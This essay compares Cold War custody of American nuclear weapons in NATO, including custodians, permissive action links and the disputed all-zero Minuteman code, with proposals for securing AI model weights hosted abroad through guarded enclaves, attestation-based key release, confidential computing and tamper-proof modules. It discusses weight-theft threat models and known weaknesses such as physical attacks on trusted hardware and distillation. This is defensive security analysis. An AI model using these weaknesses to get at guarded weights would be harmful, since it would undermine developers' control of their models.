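At least one State Department official suspected that Holifield's committee had found what many of its members hoped to find. The 1962 survey party came mostly from the Defense Department and the Atomic Energy Commission, which had less reason to embarrass the administration. *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program* (1962), written by a State Department observer who went with the party to ten sites, largely supports the committee's findings.

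The American unit at the German base had 8 officers and 48 enlisted men, and none of them were guards. German airmen controlled the gate to the alert area. The survey party could enter only because the base commander's superiors had given permission the day before. The American beside each aircraft was a custodian, responsible for keeping track of the bomb. He could use his pistol to defend his own life or at the Germans' request.

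Even the two-person rule had changed by 1962. Nobody was allowed to enter the painted circle around each aircraft alone. The planners had meant two Americans to watch each other, but the German guard now served as the second person. At the storage area about a mile away, one American controlled the gate with a German translator as his partner. Nobody seemed to have told the translator that he was supposed to stop even an American from entering a bunker alone.

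The observer concluded that allied forces could "easily help themselves" to the armed aircraft and missiles. In 1958, officials had defined custody as control tight enough that an unauthorized person would need to use force to take a weapon or information about it. A guard with a pistol meets that definition if pushing him aside counts as force. The observer remarked that a technical assault, without physical contact, now seemed to be enough to count.

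The US Army guarded its warheads better. Its custodians ran their own fenced areas, controlled the gates and could shoot to prevent unauthorised access. At one site, four were inside at all times, two of them awake and on post, and each bunker had two locks to ensure that two Americans were present. But American safeguards were weakest where unauthorised use would have been easiest. The Army's warheads were stored separately from the missiles and guns that would fire them. Jupiter missiles carried their warheads all the time, yet within a Jupiter missile base the host's men guarded the missiles that were ready to fire, while Americans tightly controlled a storage compound that rarely held a warhead.

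The observer wanted the Air Force's custodians to become real guards and wanted armed aircraft moved into American-only areas. Another suggestion was to bring in troops from a different ally, so that no country's forces would be guarding the weapons against themselves. Kennedy also had doubts about whether the arrangements were legal. According to the National Security Archive, a research institute that publishes declassified records, he stopped sending weapons to allied forces until plans for coded locks were under way.

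The host's guard can also help the Americans. When Greece and Turkey, both NATO members with American bombs on their soil, came close to all-out war in 1974, a Pentagon official checked whether the custodians were still in charge. They were, but at one air base the local army had tried to get in, and the bombs stayed safe partly because the same country's air force kept it out. In the official's account, which Kristensen quotes, the two commanders negotiated under a white flag and then went to dinner.

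### The 2008 review and what followed

In August 2007 the US Air Force lost track of six nuclear warheads for 36 hours after a crew unknowingly flew them across the United States. The Air Force then reviewed its nuclear procedures everywhere, including in Europe. Kristensen obtained a partly declassified copy of the review and published the European findings in June 2008 in *“Most” Nuclear Weapon Sites In Europe Do Not Meet US Security Requirements*.

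The reviewers found that most of the sites needed "significant additional resources" to meet the Defense Department's security requirements. At several sites, fences, lighting, support buildings and security systems needed repair. The quality of the host's guards varied by country, and some were conscripts serving only nine months. American inspectors could not arrive unannounced because the hosts and NATO required notice. Many positions in the squadrons had only one qualified person, so an illness or a posting elsewhere could leave a gap.

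Air & Space Forces Magazine read the same review more favourably to the Air Force, stressing that the reviewers attributed the shortfalls largely to the hosts and praised the experience of the munitions squadrons. It also quoted the American air commander in Europe, General Roger Brady, who said he had no questions about security. Both readings are fair. But the United States had chosen to rely on those hosts, so blaming them does not make the bombs safer. The review found that most sites fell short of the standard it applied, but it does not show that anyone came close to stealing a bomb.

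The conscripts were probably German, because Germany was the only one of the five hosts with nine-month conscription at the time. An Air Force article also said the problems were at bases other than Kleine Brogel and Volkel. Germany suspended conscription in 2011, which would have removed that weakness. The reviewers also recommended using fewer bases, and Kristensen heard that the squadron at Ghedi might leave, but it stayed.

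Security at Kleine Brogel also failed in early 2010, when Belgian peace activists from Vredesactie, which had organised trespasses there for years, climbed the fence. They walked among the aircraft shelters for about an hour and put a video of it online. The Belgian soldier who eventually stopped them appeared to be carrying an unloaded rifle. The defence ministry insisted that they had never come near a sensitive area, but the video proves that they got deep into the base. The intrusion showed that the host's outer guard could miss a group of amateurs for an hour. There is no sign that the activists opened a vault, and the video does not show whether there were bombs under the shelters they reached.

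NATO has since spent money on the sites. According to a 2014 Pentagon budget document, it had put more than $80 million into nuclear storage sites since 2000 and planned another $154 million of security improvements. By 2015, satellite images showed new double fences around shelters at Aviano and Incirlik. Those are the two bases where large American units already held the bombs, so the fences are little evidence of security at the four bases that depend most on the host. The Air Force has not published a later review of the same kind, and outsiders cannot tell whether every site now meets the requirements.

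### An American-run enclave

No published plan appears to adapt the munitions support squadron model to AI weights, but the arrangement at the air bases suggests how one would work. A local company would own and run the data centre. Inside it, an American unit would run a walled-off enclave containing every machine that holds the weights in readable form. The unit could belong to the developer or to an American cloud company, and only the unit's own vetted staff would enter the enclave without an escort.

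The enclave would have to be far larger than a vault because it must include all the machines that serve customers. The first 200 megawatts of Stargate UAE could power about 100,000 advanced chips. If most of them ran a guarded model, the enclave would take up most of the building, and its staff would need access to machines that run all day.

The two-person rule would have to cover commands that could read or move the weights, as well as physical access to the hardware. Developers have begun to do this. Anthropic said in May 2025 that its security measures for Claude Opus 4 included two-person approval for access to the weights. Such a rule can become a formality, as it did with the German translator, if the second engineer approves dozens of requests a day without understanding them.

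Vetting is slow, and it has to continue after someone is hired. In 1962 a German guard's clearance took four to six months, and a pilot's took about two years. The Air Force watched its custodians for signs of trouble, and at one base it withdrew access from two men, one of whom had family problems. A developer could run similar checks on its staff abroad where local employment law allows, but it cannot see foreign police and intelligence files unless governments help.

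An enclave would differ from a vault most in its maintenance. A bomb needs occasional servicing, while parts in a large data centre fail all the time. Meta reported 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days while training its Llama 3 model on about 16,000 chips, or about one every three hours, most of them from confirmed or suspected hardware faults. A broken machine is less disruptive when a model is answering questions than during training, but somebody still has to replace it.

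The Air Force uses a mobile workshop to service the bombs where they are stored. The enclave's staff could similarly make repairs inside the enclave and destroy failed drives there, so that nothing that had held the weights left intact. Parts brought in are also a risk, because a spy could alter them before they arrived. The American unit would need to control its own stock of spares, buy them without revealing which site they were for, and test samples before installing any. Local contractors could still work on anything outside the enclave.

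### What the enclave must withstand

The usual measure of security for AI weights comes from *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research institute RAND. The report defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should stop.

| Level | Attacker it should stop | RAND's illustration of the attacker's means |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs | One hobbyist, several days, up to $1,000 |
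| SL2 | Opportunistic professionals | One capable hacker, several weeks, up to $10,000 |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | Ten experts, several months, up to $1 million |
| SL4 | Routine operations by leading state agencies | 100 people, a year, up to $10 million |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 people, several years, up to $1 billion |

SL3 would not be enough for a model that a foreign intelligence service wanted, wherever the model was kept. For an enclave abroad, SL4 looks like the minimum. A developer putting its strongest model there should plan for SL5, because such a model would be worth a state's best effort to steal. RAND judged in 2024 that AI companies could not reach SL5 soon and would need help from national security agencies. Since 2025 the SL5 Task Force has been working out the technical requirements in more detail, with RAND's level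 as its target.

RAND's scale ranks attackers by skill and resources. It has no separate level for a state that also supplies the building's electricity and commands the police outside. An enclave that met SL4 in Virginia could therefore be less secure in Abu Dhabi with identical equipment, because an attacking host state would already have that control.

### What the host would still run

Even with a strict enclave, the host or its companies would remain responsible for keeping the site running. The remedies in the table are inferred from ordinary data-centre practice and from the air bases.

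| Host's duty | What it lets the host do | A partial remedy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Electricity | Stop the model, or force the machines to restart at a moment the host chooses | Batteries that last long enough for a controlled shutdown |
| Cooling | Overheat the machines, or create a reason to send in repair crews | Pipes that stop at the wall, with American staff maintaining everything inside |
| Land and building | Keep the plans, build next door, hide equipment in walls or ducts | American inspection during construction and afterwards |
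| Network lines | Cut the service, or record encrypted traffic and its timing | Encryption, and cables from more than one company |
| Outer guard | Keep American staff out, let intruders in, or delay help | An inner guard with its own link to the outside |

Control of the utilities gives the host leverage over the service but does little to help it steal the model. Cutting the power wipes the chips' working memory, and the copies on disk can stay encrypted. The outer guard matters more, because whoever controls the gate decides who gets to the wall and how long they can stay there.

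The enclave's own guards might be able to do little about that. A private company's guards in Abu Dhabi have only the powers that Emirati law gives them, and they could hardly fight the Emirati police. They would be more like the Air Force custodian of 1962 than the Army's armed guards. They could realistically delay an intruder, raise the alarm and give the machines time to shut down.

At the Jupiter bases, the Americans could not reach their own warheads unless the host's crew operated the equipment that lowered the missile. A similar dependence could arise in a data centre if the local operator ran the door locks, the fire system or the software that controls the power. The American unit should therefore be able to enter the enclave and shut it down without asking anyone. It should also have a written right to inspect the whole building without notice, which the Air Force's inspectors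 still lacked in 2008.

### Theft that leaves the original in place

A B61-12 weighs more than 300 kilograms. A thief would have to open the vault, lift the bomb out and drive it past several fences, and the squadron would later find it missing. An administrator with valid access to a model's weights can copy the files through the connection he uses for work, without the guard at the door noticing anything unusual.

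In 1962 the Air Force did worry about one threat of this kind, that someone might secretly X-ray a bomb to learn its design without moving it. Two specialists at the German base therefore monitored each weekly convoy for radiography and swept the important areas once a month. They had found nothing. When Americans made the final adjustment to a bomb on an alert aircraft, they worked behind a screen while the German guards looked away.

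In *Operation of NATO Stockpile Program*, the State Department observer complained that the Air Force's arrangements were better at protecting information about the weapons than at preventing allies from using them, although unauthorised use would have been far worse. For AI weights, the two dangers largely coincide, because a thief would use the information itself. The screen and the X-ray checks are therefore better models for an enclave than the sentry beside the aircraft.

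But the Americans behind the screen already knew the secret, and the screen could not stop them from passing it on. This weakness is worse in an enclave, because an administrator can take a copy of the whole model, while an airman could at most describe part of a bomb. More guards would not help much. The developer would do better to let very few people read the weights and have everyone else use software that returns the model's answers but never its files. Someone other than the administrators would have to control that software, because otherwise the administrators could change it.

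## How permissive action links lock a weapon

A permissive action link (PAL) is a coded lock built into a nuclear weapon, so a thief who gets past the guards and vault still needs the code to arm it. The Department of Defense's *Nuclear Weapon Use Control* (1996), a chapter of a Pentagon safety manual, describes a modest purpose for PALs, which is to make authorised use possible and "delay" anyone else.

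The designs are secret, and much of what outsiders know comes from Bellovin, a computer security researcher who pieced it together from declassified papers and published work. His *Permissive Action Links and the History of Public Key Cryptography* (2004) lists four groups the locks should stop: enemy countries, terrorists, rogue or pressured American troops, and America's own allies. The allies were the original reason for the locks. Sandia National Laboratories, which engineers the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, dates its first PAL to 1960, the year of the congressional inspection.

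### Kennedy's order of June 1962

On 6 June 1962 Kennedy signed National Security Action Memorandum 160 (NSAM 160), preserved with a supporting report as the White House's *Permissive Links for Nuclear Weapons in NATO* (1962). The memorandum committed the government to buying locks for every nuclear weapon it had sent or would send to NATO commands, for both American and allied forces. Kennedy also ordered urgent research into better locks.

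His science adviser, Jerome Wiesner, had written the report a week earlier. Wiesner described four aims, each technically harder than the one before:

1. Stop a deranged individual from using a weapon.
2. Meet the legal and political requirements of American control.
3. Stop American or allied forces from using weapons without authority in a crisis or a battle.
4. Make a weapon useless to an organised group or foreign state that seized it.

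Wiesner thought existing safeguards partly met the first aim. He did not think any available lock could fully achieve the fourth, which would require a weapon that destroyed itself when someone tried to bypass the lock. The available equipment left "something to be desired", but he expected it to deter unauthorised use by troops who held the weapons. He then estimated the cost of five programmes.

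| Programme | Weapons to lock | Expected completion | Total cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| I | Jupiter missiles in Italy and Turkey, and bombs for allied aircraft on alert | June 1963 | $2.9 million |
| II | All weapons for allied forces, except those for British delivery systems based in Britain | October 1963 | $8.1 million |
| III | Programme II plus the British exception | December 1963 | $10.2 million |
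| IV | Programme III plus American forces' weapons committed to NATO, except those on American systems based in Britain | March 1964 | $15.2 million |
| V | Programme IV plus that exception and the bombs for American carrier aircraft in European waters | August 1964 | $23.4 million |

Kennedy chose the fifth option. It cost eight times as much as the first, which would have dealt with the weapons that worried Congress most, but it meant the allies did not have to accept locks that American forces in Europe lacked.

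Wiesner also saw that the control a lock provides depends on who is allowed to hold its code. Any level of command could hold it, and in an emergency headquarters could even give it to the American custodian beside the weapon, which would restore the readiness and degree of control that existed before the locks. This flexibility made the programme easier for commanders to accept, but it also meant that a working lock could add almost no control.

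### From combination locks to category F

The first locks were mechanical. On some bombs, a combination lock covered the socket where the crew had to insert an arming plug before the weapon would work. Wiesner proposed keeping the plugs for these bombs, and for short-range missiles and artillery shells, in safes that would destroy their contents if someone broke in. Later combination locks allowed split knowledge, in which two people each knew half of the code and neither could open the lock alone.

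The electromechanical and electronic locks that followed have category letters. For several categories, the Department of State's *Control Systems and Combination Locks* (1975) lists the weapons that carried the locks. Its catalogue date is probably too early, because the list mentions the Department of Energy, which Congress created in 1977. The table combines this list with Bellovin's research. Published accounts disagree about some details, and none includes a category E.

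| Lock | Weapons on the list | Code | What it could do |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Combination lock | Artillery shells, demolition charges, Honest John and Nike Hercules missiles | 3 to 5 digits | Block access to a socket, circuit or control |
| Category A | Pershing missiles | 4 digits, or 5 in some accounts | Accept a code from a portable device plugged into the warhead |
| Category B | Early B61s and three older types of bomb, and the Walleye glide bomb | 4 digits | Accept a code from the cockpit; relock; take a new code |
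| Category C | None | 6 digits | Disable the weapon after too many wrong codes |
| Category D | Later B61s, Lance missiles, newer artillery shells | 6 digits | Accept several codes with different functions |
| Category F | None | 12 digits | Do much the same as category D, with a longer code |

Category C may only be a late version of B, since some later B locks also limited the number of tries. Category D was a larger change for commanders. Its six unlocking codes let a headquarters release one group of weapons with a single message and leave the rest locked. Other codes disabled the weapon, or gave a realistic response in an exercise without unlocking it.

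Rekeying, which means giving a lock a new code, limits the damage if somebody leaks the old one. But each new code must reach the right people and nobody else. The Air Force still changes the codes for its intercontinental missiles every year, and Air Force Global Strike Command announced in April 2024 that airmen at one missile base had moved this work from a manual procedure to a remote one. Bellovin found that air bases held PAL codes in encrypted form. Staff must destroy these codes early in an emergency.

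The president uses the codes he carries to prove to the military that an order comes from him. Those codes do not unlock a bomb. When Jimmy Carter's card went to the cleaners by mistake, anyone who found it would still have needed access to a bomb and its PAL code.

### Guessing the code or going round it

The real limit is secret, but suppose a lock allows five guesses before it disables the weapon. A thief who tries five different codes has a 5 in 1 million chance of guessing a random six-digit code and a 5 in 1 trillion chance of guessing a twelve-digit one. If any of six codes will unlock the weapon, as in category D, the thief's chance with six digits rises only to about 30 in 1 million.

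Much of the lock's security comes from the limit on guesses. Without it, a thief who took ten seconds per attempt could try every four-digit code in about 28 hours and every six-digit code in about 116 days.

A thief would do better to try to bypass the lock than to guess the code. If his chance of bypassing it is one in a thousand, which is also an assumed figure, he is 200 times as likely to succeed that way as by guessing a six-digit code. Doubling the length of the code would remove almost all of the risk of a correct guess but would not reduce the risk of a bypass.

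In a January 1961 memo, Harold Agnew of Los Alamos described a prototype with two parts joined by a cable. The user would enter the code through a connector on the outside. A decoder in a "relatively inaccessible location" inside the weapon would check the code and keep critical arming circuits interrupted until it received the right signal. Anyone trying to bypass the decoder would first have to take the weapon apart. Some early locks also carried false markings to mislead anyone who opened the weapon without its manual.

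Burying the lock could only delay an intruder. An official who visited the weapons laboratories in 1962 reported that an intruder who could dismantle a warhead would need two to four hours to get past Sandia's simple lock, which was intended mainly for the Jupiters. The Livermore laboratory was developing a stronger device that was also supposed to resist tampering and sabotage, but it would take several years and would not fit existing weapons. Without clear instructions, scientists at both laboratories were setting their own objectives and did not know who in the chain of command would hold the code.

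Wiesner wanted Livermore's idea for his fourth aim. The designers made the weapon disable itself when someone interfered with the lock, instead of trying to build an unbreakable lock. Peter Stein and Peter Feaver wrote in a 1987 study of weapons control that the laboratory had shown by 1964 that this would work and that categories D and F used it. A disabled weapon would have to go back to the factory. They reported a belief that even a thief with the drawings and the skills of a national laboratory could not set one off without the code.

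Outsiders cannot check that claim. Bellovin thinks people could have bypassed the early locks with difficulty, but that the newest category appears impossible to bypass. Official descriptions are more modest. Admiral Gerald Miller told Congress in 1976 that PALs reduced the probability of an unauthorised detonation, and the 1996 manual still refers to delay. The manual also treats active protection, which detects tampering and disables the warhead, as a separate feature from the PAL. A weapon may therefore have a coded lock without the protection that makes the lock hard to bypass.

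How the newer locks work inside is mostly conjecture. Bellovin's preferred guess is that the early ones used rotors, like those in wartime cipher machines, to interrupt the electrical path that fires the weapon, and that later ones use a microprocessor to control the switches. He also considers whether the weapon encrypts the stored timing of its firing sequence, but he found no published evidence of this and gives several reasons it would be hard. Agnew's memo supports the general idea that the lock interrupts a circuit, at least for the prototype. At the end of his 2004 talk, Bellovin admitted that he still knew nothing definite about how PALs work.

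He draws a general rule that does not depend on the details of the case. The designer of a lock should find and block the one path that every use of the weapon must take. A lock anywhere else can be sound and still fail, because a thief can use another path.

### Devices that prevent accidents

PALs are distinct from the parts that keep a bomb from going off in a crash or a fire, though many accounts confuse the two. The Department of Defense sets separate standards for deliberate misuse and for accidents, and *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories* (Stevens, 2001) treats safety, security and use control as three disciplines with their own histories.

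The main safety device is a barrier that keeps stray electricity away from the detonation system. The Nuclear Weapon Archive's *Principles of Nuclear Weapons Security and Safety* (1997) calls the protected space an exclusion zone. Power can enter it only through switches called strong links. One strong link closes when it receives a specific signal showing that a person intends to use the weapon, and another closes when sensors detect the motion of a real flight. Engineers estimate that each link fails in fewer than one in a thousand accidents. If the failures are independent, both links fail in fewer than one in a million accidents.

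Multiplying the two switches' odds of failure works for accidents, because a fire that happens to defeat one switch is no more likely to defeat the other. It would be a mistake to do the same for a thief, who has probably learned something about the second switch by learning to defeat the first.

A PAL also differs from a safety switch in that its code must stay secret to be of any use. Bellovin describes a safety switch that operates only after receiving a specific pattern of 24 binary digits. There are nearly 17 million such patterns, more than there are six-digit codes, so an accident such as an aircraft fire is very unlikely to produce the right one. But the pattern is unclassified, so the switch offers little protection against a thief, who can look it up.

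Use control devices and safety devices affect each other. According to *Nuclear Surety*, a chapter of the Pentagon's handbook on nuclear matters, a weapon must always detonate when the president authorises it and never otherwise. Even a lock that prevented unauthorised use would violate this requirement if it made an accident more likely or jammed in war. The 1996 manual therefore requires engineers to check every use control design for safety.

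### The slow rollout

Work on locks for the Jupiter missiles began before Kennedy's order. According to Sandia National Laboratories' *History of the Mk 49 Warhead*, the Atomic Energy Commission asked for a lock in April 1962, Sandia released a design with a coded switch on 25 September, and the warheads were refitted four days later. The refitting was probably not complete by then, because the Jupiters in Turkey reportedly still had no locks in October, during the Cuban missile crisis. On Kennedy's orders, the Joint Chiefs of Staff told the American commander there to destroy the missiles if necessary to prevent a launch without the president's permission.

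The wider programme fell behind schedule despite strong backing. The National Security Council's *Assignment of Highest National Priority to Project PAL* (1963) gave it top government priority that March. Wiesner had expected to finish the whole job by August 1964, but a letter from the Department of Defense (1964) that July contained a modified schedule with requirements running to 1966.

Ten years later, during the Greek–Turkish crisis of 1974, the secretary of defense learned that many tactical weapons still had no PAL, and the military needed another two years to finish installing them. Even then, the locks varied widely in quality. In 1981 about half of the American nuclear weapons in Europe still had mechanical locks.

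Wiesner had proposed combination locks for certain bombs until something better was ready. On the State Department's list, the simplest locks, which were mechanical, are mostly on the small weapons that a thief could most easily take away: artillery shells, demolition charges and short-range missiles. One of the demolition charges was light enough for a single soldier to carry.

### The eight zeros

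Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer who became a researcher and campaigner against nuclear weapons, claimed that for years the secret code for Minuteman missiles in silos in the United States was 00000000. Bellovin also attributes the code to those missiles. Blair's claim covered only them, but a popular version of the story applies it to America's nuclear weapons in general.

Kennedy's order, NSAM 160, covered weapons for NATO commands. Minuteman was a separate question, which the Department of Defense's *Permissive link for Minuteman* (1963) put off until a feasibility study was ready. But retellings often attach the Minuteman launch code story to PALs in general. Today I Found Out's *For Nearly Two Decades the Nuclear Launch Code at all Minuteman Silos* says that NSAM 160 was meant to put a PAL on every American nuclear weapon, and Offgrid's *Nuclear Knowledge* refers to an "all-zero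 PAL launch code".

The House Armed Services Committee asked the Pentagon whether the launch code for Minuteman missiles had really been 00000000. Nextgov's *Pentagon Insists Nuclear Missile Launch Code Was Never '00000000'* (2014) reports the Pentagon's reply that such a code "has never been used to enable a MM [Minuteman] ICBM". According to the blog Commonplace Facts (2020), the Pentagon also said that a crew must first enable a missile and then command it to launch from two separate control centres, using codes that the centres do not store.

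Blair (2015) answered by citing Air Force manuals. According to the 1973 edition, the code switches on the enabling panel would normally be set to 00000000. The launch checklist included a step for turning a switch to enable a missile, but none for entering a code. The March 1978 edition required crews to insert an unlock code that would arrive with the launch order.

According to a declassified history of Strategic Air Command, which ran the missiles, the change came about because commanders wanted to let one member of each two-person crew sleep on duty. In 1977 they set out to remove the enabling code from the control centres. This fits Blair's account well, because the code must have been there before then. The history also suggests how the Air Force may have defended its answer. If the zeros were the panel's ordinary setting, an official could say that they were not really a code, and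 the statement that control centres do not store codes is true of the system after 1977. Blair is a party to the dispute, but he cites page numbers, and the Air Force's reply as reported does not address the old manuals.

The evidence therefore supports Blair's account of the silos. The crews still had to turn their launch keys together, so one person could not launch alone, but the all-zero code added no obstacle for a crew that wanted to launch without orders. This does not show that anyone set the PALs on bombs in Europe to zeros, but it does show that Wiesner's warning was practical, because a code kept beside the weapon does not stop the people who work there from using it.

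### Why the military accepted the locks

American commanders resisted PALs at first. They resented the suggestion that the president could not trust them, and they feared that a lock might fail when they needed the weapon. The Joint Chiefs argued that no single device could improve both safety and readiness. Officials settled on the name "permissive" action link because earlier versions, which sources give as "prohibited", "proscribed" or "prescribed", made the device sound like an obstacle.

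Wiesner tried to ease fears about reliability by pointing out that the equipment was simple and would not make the weapons less dependable. Bellovin thinks a different argument persuaded the generals. With locks, they could place tactical weapons near the front, because a Soviet unit that captured them could not use them. In a crisis, they could also disperse weapons from a few large depots, where an enemy could destroy them together, to many sites. Kennedy's halt on sending weapons to allied forces gave the generals a more immediate reason to accept the locks.

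The same reasoning fits the Navy's submarine missiles, which had no PALs. They were hard to capture, no ally had custody of them, and a code might not reach a submerged boat in time. The Navy relied instead on procedures that required several keys and much of the crew, and it added a use control system only in the 1990s.

The argument for dispersal was sound if the locks were good. A lock lowers the chance that a captured weapon is usable, but if commanders rely on it to put more weapons in exposed places, the chance of capture rises. The weapons that still had mechanical locks two decades after Kennedy's order were the artillery shells and demolition charges most likely to be near the front. For these, it was safer to assume that a lock would delay a capable enemy for some hours, and that American forces would have to recover or destroy the weapon in that time.

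## Whether AI weights can be locked in the same way

According to Hatz, Jeffrey Ding's 2024 study of nuclear safety cooperation discussed "Permissive Action Links for AI" as a technology that rival powers might try to share. RAND's *How Might the United States Engage with China on AI Security* (2025) similarly cites Washington's cooperation with Moscow on PALs during the Cold War, and suggests that the United States may again want to keep a competitor safer for America's own benefit.

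Hosting raises a different problem because the developer wants sole control of a lock on a machine in a friendly country. There seems to be no published design modelled on a permissive action link for this purpose, but cloud companies already sell most of the parts of something similar.

### Encrypted weights and a key from home

*AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore et al., 2026) explains that ordinary encryption cannot protect weights while the chips are computing with them. Confidential computing is meant to close this gap by running the model in an isolated area of the processor, called a trusted execution environment, that the machine's operating system and administrators cannot read.

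With such processors, a developer in Virginia could serve a model from Abu Dhabi like this:

1. The developer encrypts the weights at home and sends the encrypted files abroad. The key stays in the United States.
2. The machine in Abu Dhabi starts up. As each piece of software loads, the processor computes a short digital fingerprint of it, which would change if anyone altered the software.
3. The processor lists the fingerprints in a report and signs it with a secret that its manufacturer built in. This is attestation.
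4. A key service in the United States checks the signature and compares the fingerprints with a list of approved software. If anything differs, it refuses to send the key.
5. If the report passes, the service sends the key in a form that only the isolated area can read. The software there decrypts the weights into protected memory and starts answering questions.
6. The permission lasts for a set time, perhaps a day. To carry on after that, the machine has to send a new report and pass again.

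The key service must also verify that the machine receiving the key is the one that produced the report. *Bilateral Protection for Private LoRA Inference with Intel TDX* (2026) credits the basic solution to Knauth and colleagues, who in 2018 tied the report to the encrypted connection that carries the secret.

The chips that do most of the arithmetic need protection too. One earlier approach kept part of the work in a protected processor and passed the rest to an ordinary graphics chip. That hid the customer's questions but exposed the weights to the unprotected chip. Nvidia has since added a confidential mode to its AI chips. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey of the field, describes it as the most mature system of its kind for AI. A large model runs on many chips at once, so the traffic between them also needs protection.

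The time limit is weaker than it sounds, because the encryption key still works after a day and the service cannot take it back. The software in the isolated area has to erase the key and the readable weights when the renewal fails. The developer has some reason to trust the software to do this, because the service released the key only after confirming which software was running. But the software needs a reliable clock, and the host controls the machine's ordinary clock.

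The time limit is a compromise between control and reliability. With a one-day limit, a machine could keep running for almost a day after the service decided to refuse it. If the limit were one minute, a broken cable could stop a bank's model before anyone found the break. American commanders had a similar worry about PALs.

### Which parts exist

Most features of a PAL have some counterpart for weights, but the match is loosest for the limit on wrong codes. A PAL needs that limit because its code is short. A 256-bit encryption key has about 10^77 possible values, too many for anyone to find it by guessing. An intruder would do better to get the key service to accept a machine it should reject, so the closest counterpart to the limit is the service's refusal of such machines.

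| PAL feature | Counterpart for hosted weights | State in late 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Secret code | Decryption key kept in the United States | On sale |
| Limit on wrong codes | Key service that refuses a machine with the wrong report | On sale |
| Rekeying | Encrypting the stored weights again under a new key | On sale |
| Disabling the weapon | Erasing the key and the readable weights | Developers can build it from products on sale |
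| Protective skin | Hardware that detects tampering and wipes itself | On sale for small devices that store keys; proposed for AI chips |
| Lock that stays with a stolen weapon | Weights that run only on one machine | Research prototypes |
| Interrupted firing circuit | Chips that stop without a renewed licence | Proposed |

Microsoft and Amazon sell key services that can be set to release a key only after an acceptable report. Microsoft also sells a service that runs a language model inside a protected virtual machine. According to *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026), the service comes with a publicly checkable policy that specifies which versions of the model and its software are approved. Anthropic has published a design for confidential inference. The paper concludes that serving language models this way is becoming feasible.

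Gekker and colleagues report that Microsoft is working with OpenAI, and Amazon with Anthropic, to bring confidential inference into regular use. In their view, it lets a developer run a closed model on hardware it does not own while keeping control of the weights, which is what hosting abroad requires. But they describe a substantial gap between demonstrations and working systems. Managing keys for thousands of machines is complicated, and engineers who cannot look inside the protected memory have trouble monitoring a system or investigating a break-in. Chips from different manufacturers also lack a common standard for checking their reports. Neither paper says that any developer already protects its strongest model abroad in this way.

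*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) is more cautious. It sorts possible controls on AI hardware by how close they are to use, and lists attestation reliable enough for regulation or treaties among those that still need research. Confidential computing can sell despite this because a bank may be satisfied with a report that protects its data from a curious administrator. A government has to ask whether the report would still be reliable if the state that controls the building wanted to falsify it.

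### A lock that has to stay open

A PAL can stay locked from the day a bomb arrives in Belgium until the day it leaves. An encrypted backup of the weights can also stay locked, but a model in service has to be unlocked all day on every machine that runs it. The key service controls which machines may decrypt the weights, but once they are decrypted, their secrecy depends on those machines' processors.

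A thief needs only one readable copy of the weights, and a large site could have thousands. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, would need about 13 of Nvidia's H100 chips just to hold it, which in practice means two ordinary eight-chip servers. A site with 100,000 such chips could therefore be running about 6,000 readable copies at once.

Commercial pressure tends to spread the copies further. *CloakLM* (2026) points out that developers serve models from rented, shared and widely scattered machines, and that the weights stay the same over millions of requests. An intruder therefore has many places to look and plenty of time. *CloakLM* proposes making the weights harder to find by disguising their arrangement in a chip's memory. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends keeping a model's weights at a few sites with extremely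 strong security. This is almost the opposite of commercial practice, and it becomes harder with each new host.

Confidential computing is also limited because, according to *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto*, its designers meant it to stop software attacks, such as those by someone who controls the operating system or the program that divides a server among several customers. This makes it useful against a cloud company's administrators and hackers who have broken into the network, but a host government could also send people into the building to attack the hardware directly.

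In 2025, researchers showed that someone with physical access to a machine can defeat the protection on some confidential-computing hardware. Intel and AMD replied that those products are not designed to stop physical attacks of this kind, which is reasonable when the customers are clouds that guard their own buildings. Confidential computing therefore cannot replace the American-run enclave for weights abroad, because its protection is reliable only while somebody keeps intruders away from the machines. The two work well together, since the guards keep outsiders from the hardware and the isolated memory keeps most of the enclave's own staff from reading the weights.

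Even without a break-in, the developer has to trust the chipmaker. Wiesner warned that the control a PAL provides depends on who holds its code. In a confidential-computing system, the developer can hold the key to the weights, but the chipmaker controls the secrets that make the attestation reports believable. If those secrets leaked, the reports would prove very little.

Gekker and colleagues doubt that current systems could withstand a sustained attack by a leading state. They say even the most advanced systems rely on dozens of components, and a failure in any of them could expose the weights. Three of the twelve authors work for Irregular, a company that sells security testing to AI developers and might profit from this finding. But the manufacturers' own position on physical attacks supports their conclusion.

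A lock that only delays a thief is also less useful for weights than for bombs. A delay of several hours may be enough to recover a stolen bomb, because soldiers will be looking for it. Someone who has copied disguised weights can work on them for years, and the developer may never notice the theft. The delay then helps only if it outlasts the model's value. A commercial model might keep its value for a couple of years, but a model with dangerous abilities may stay dangerous for much longer.

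### Hardware that wipes itself

The closest existing equivalent of a PAL that disables its weapon after tampering is the hardware security module, a small tamper-resistant device that banks and cloud companies use to store keys. Some modules erase their keys when they detect an intrusion. A developer could keep the key to its weights in one, but it would still have to send the key to much larger and less protected chips whenever it ran the model.

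Gekker and colleagues propose putting the whole computation inside such a device, which they call a secure weight module. An AI chip would sit in a hardened enclosure that erased its secrets if someone tried to open it. The weights would go into a section of memory that can be written only once. Questions and answers would use a separate section, and the fixed circuits connecting the two would keep weights from passing into the part that communicates with the outside. The chip would have no operating system and could perform only the few operations needed to run a model.

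This would solve much of the problem of a lock that is open all day. The model could always be available for use, but nobody, including the developer's administrators, would have a command for reading the weights. It would suit a site that had to meet RAND's highest security level, SL5.

No such module exists. Building one is much harder than building a device to store keys, because it has to contain the equivalent of a full AI chip and keep it cool and supplied with data. Existing standards for tamper resistance were not written for attacks by leading states. Gekker and colleagues cite estimates of 18 months to four years for developing the physical protection alone, and they think the complete module is probably several years from production. They suggest that it should slow the model by less than 10%, since developers are unlikely to accept a much larger slowdown.

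Even a perfect module would have to output the model's answers. A competitor can train its own model on many of them, a technique known as distillation, and gain some of the original's abilities without seeing its weights. The authors suggest giving customers less detail in each answer and watching for suspicious patterns of questions, but they call the problem unsolved for many uses. A PAL has no comparable weakness, because a locked bomb reveals nothing while it is stored in its vault.

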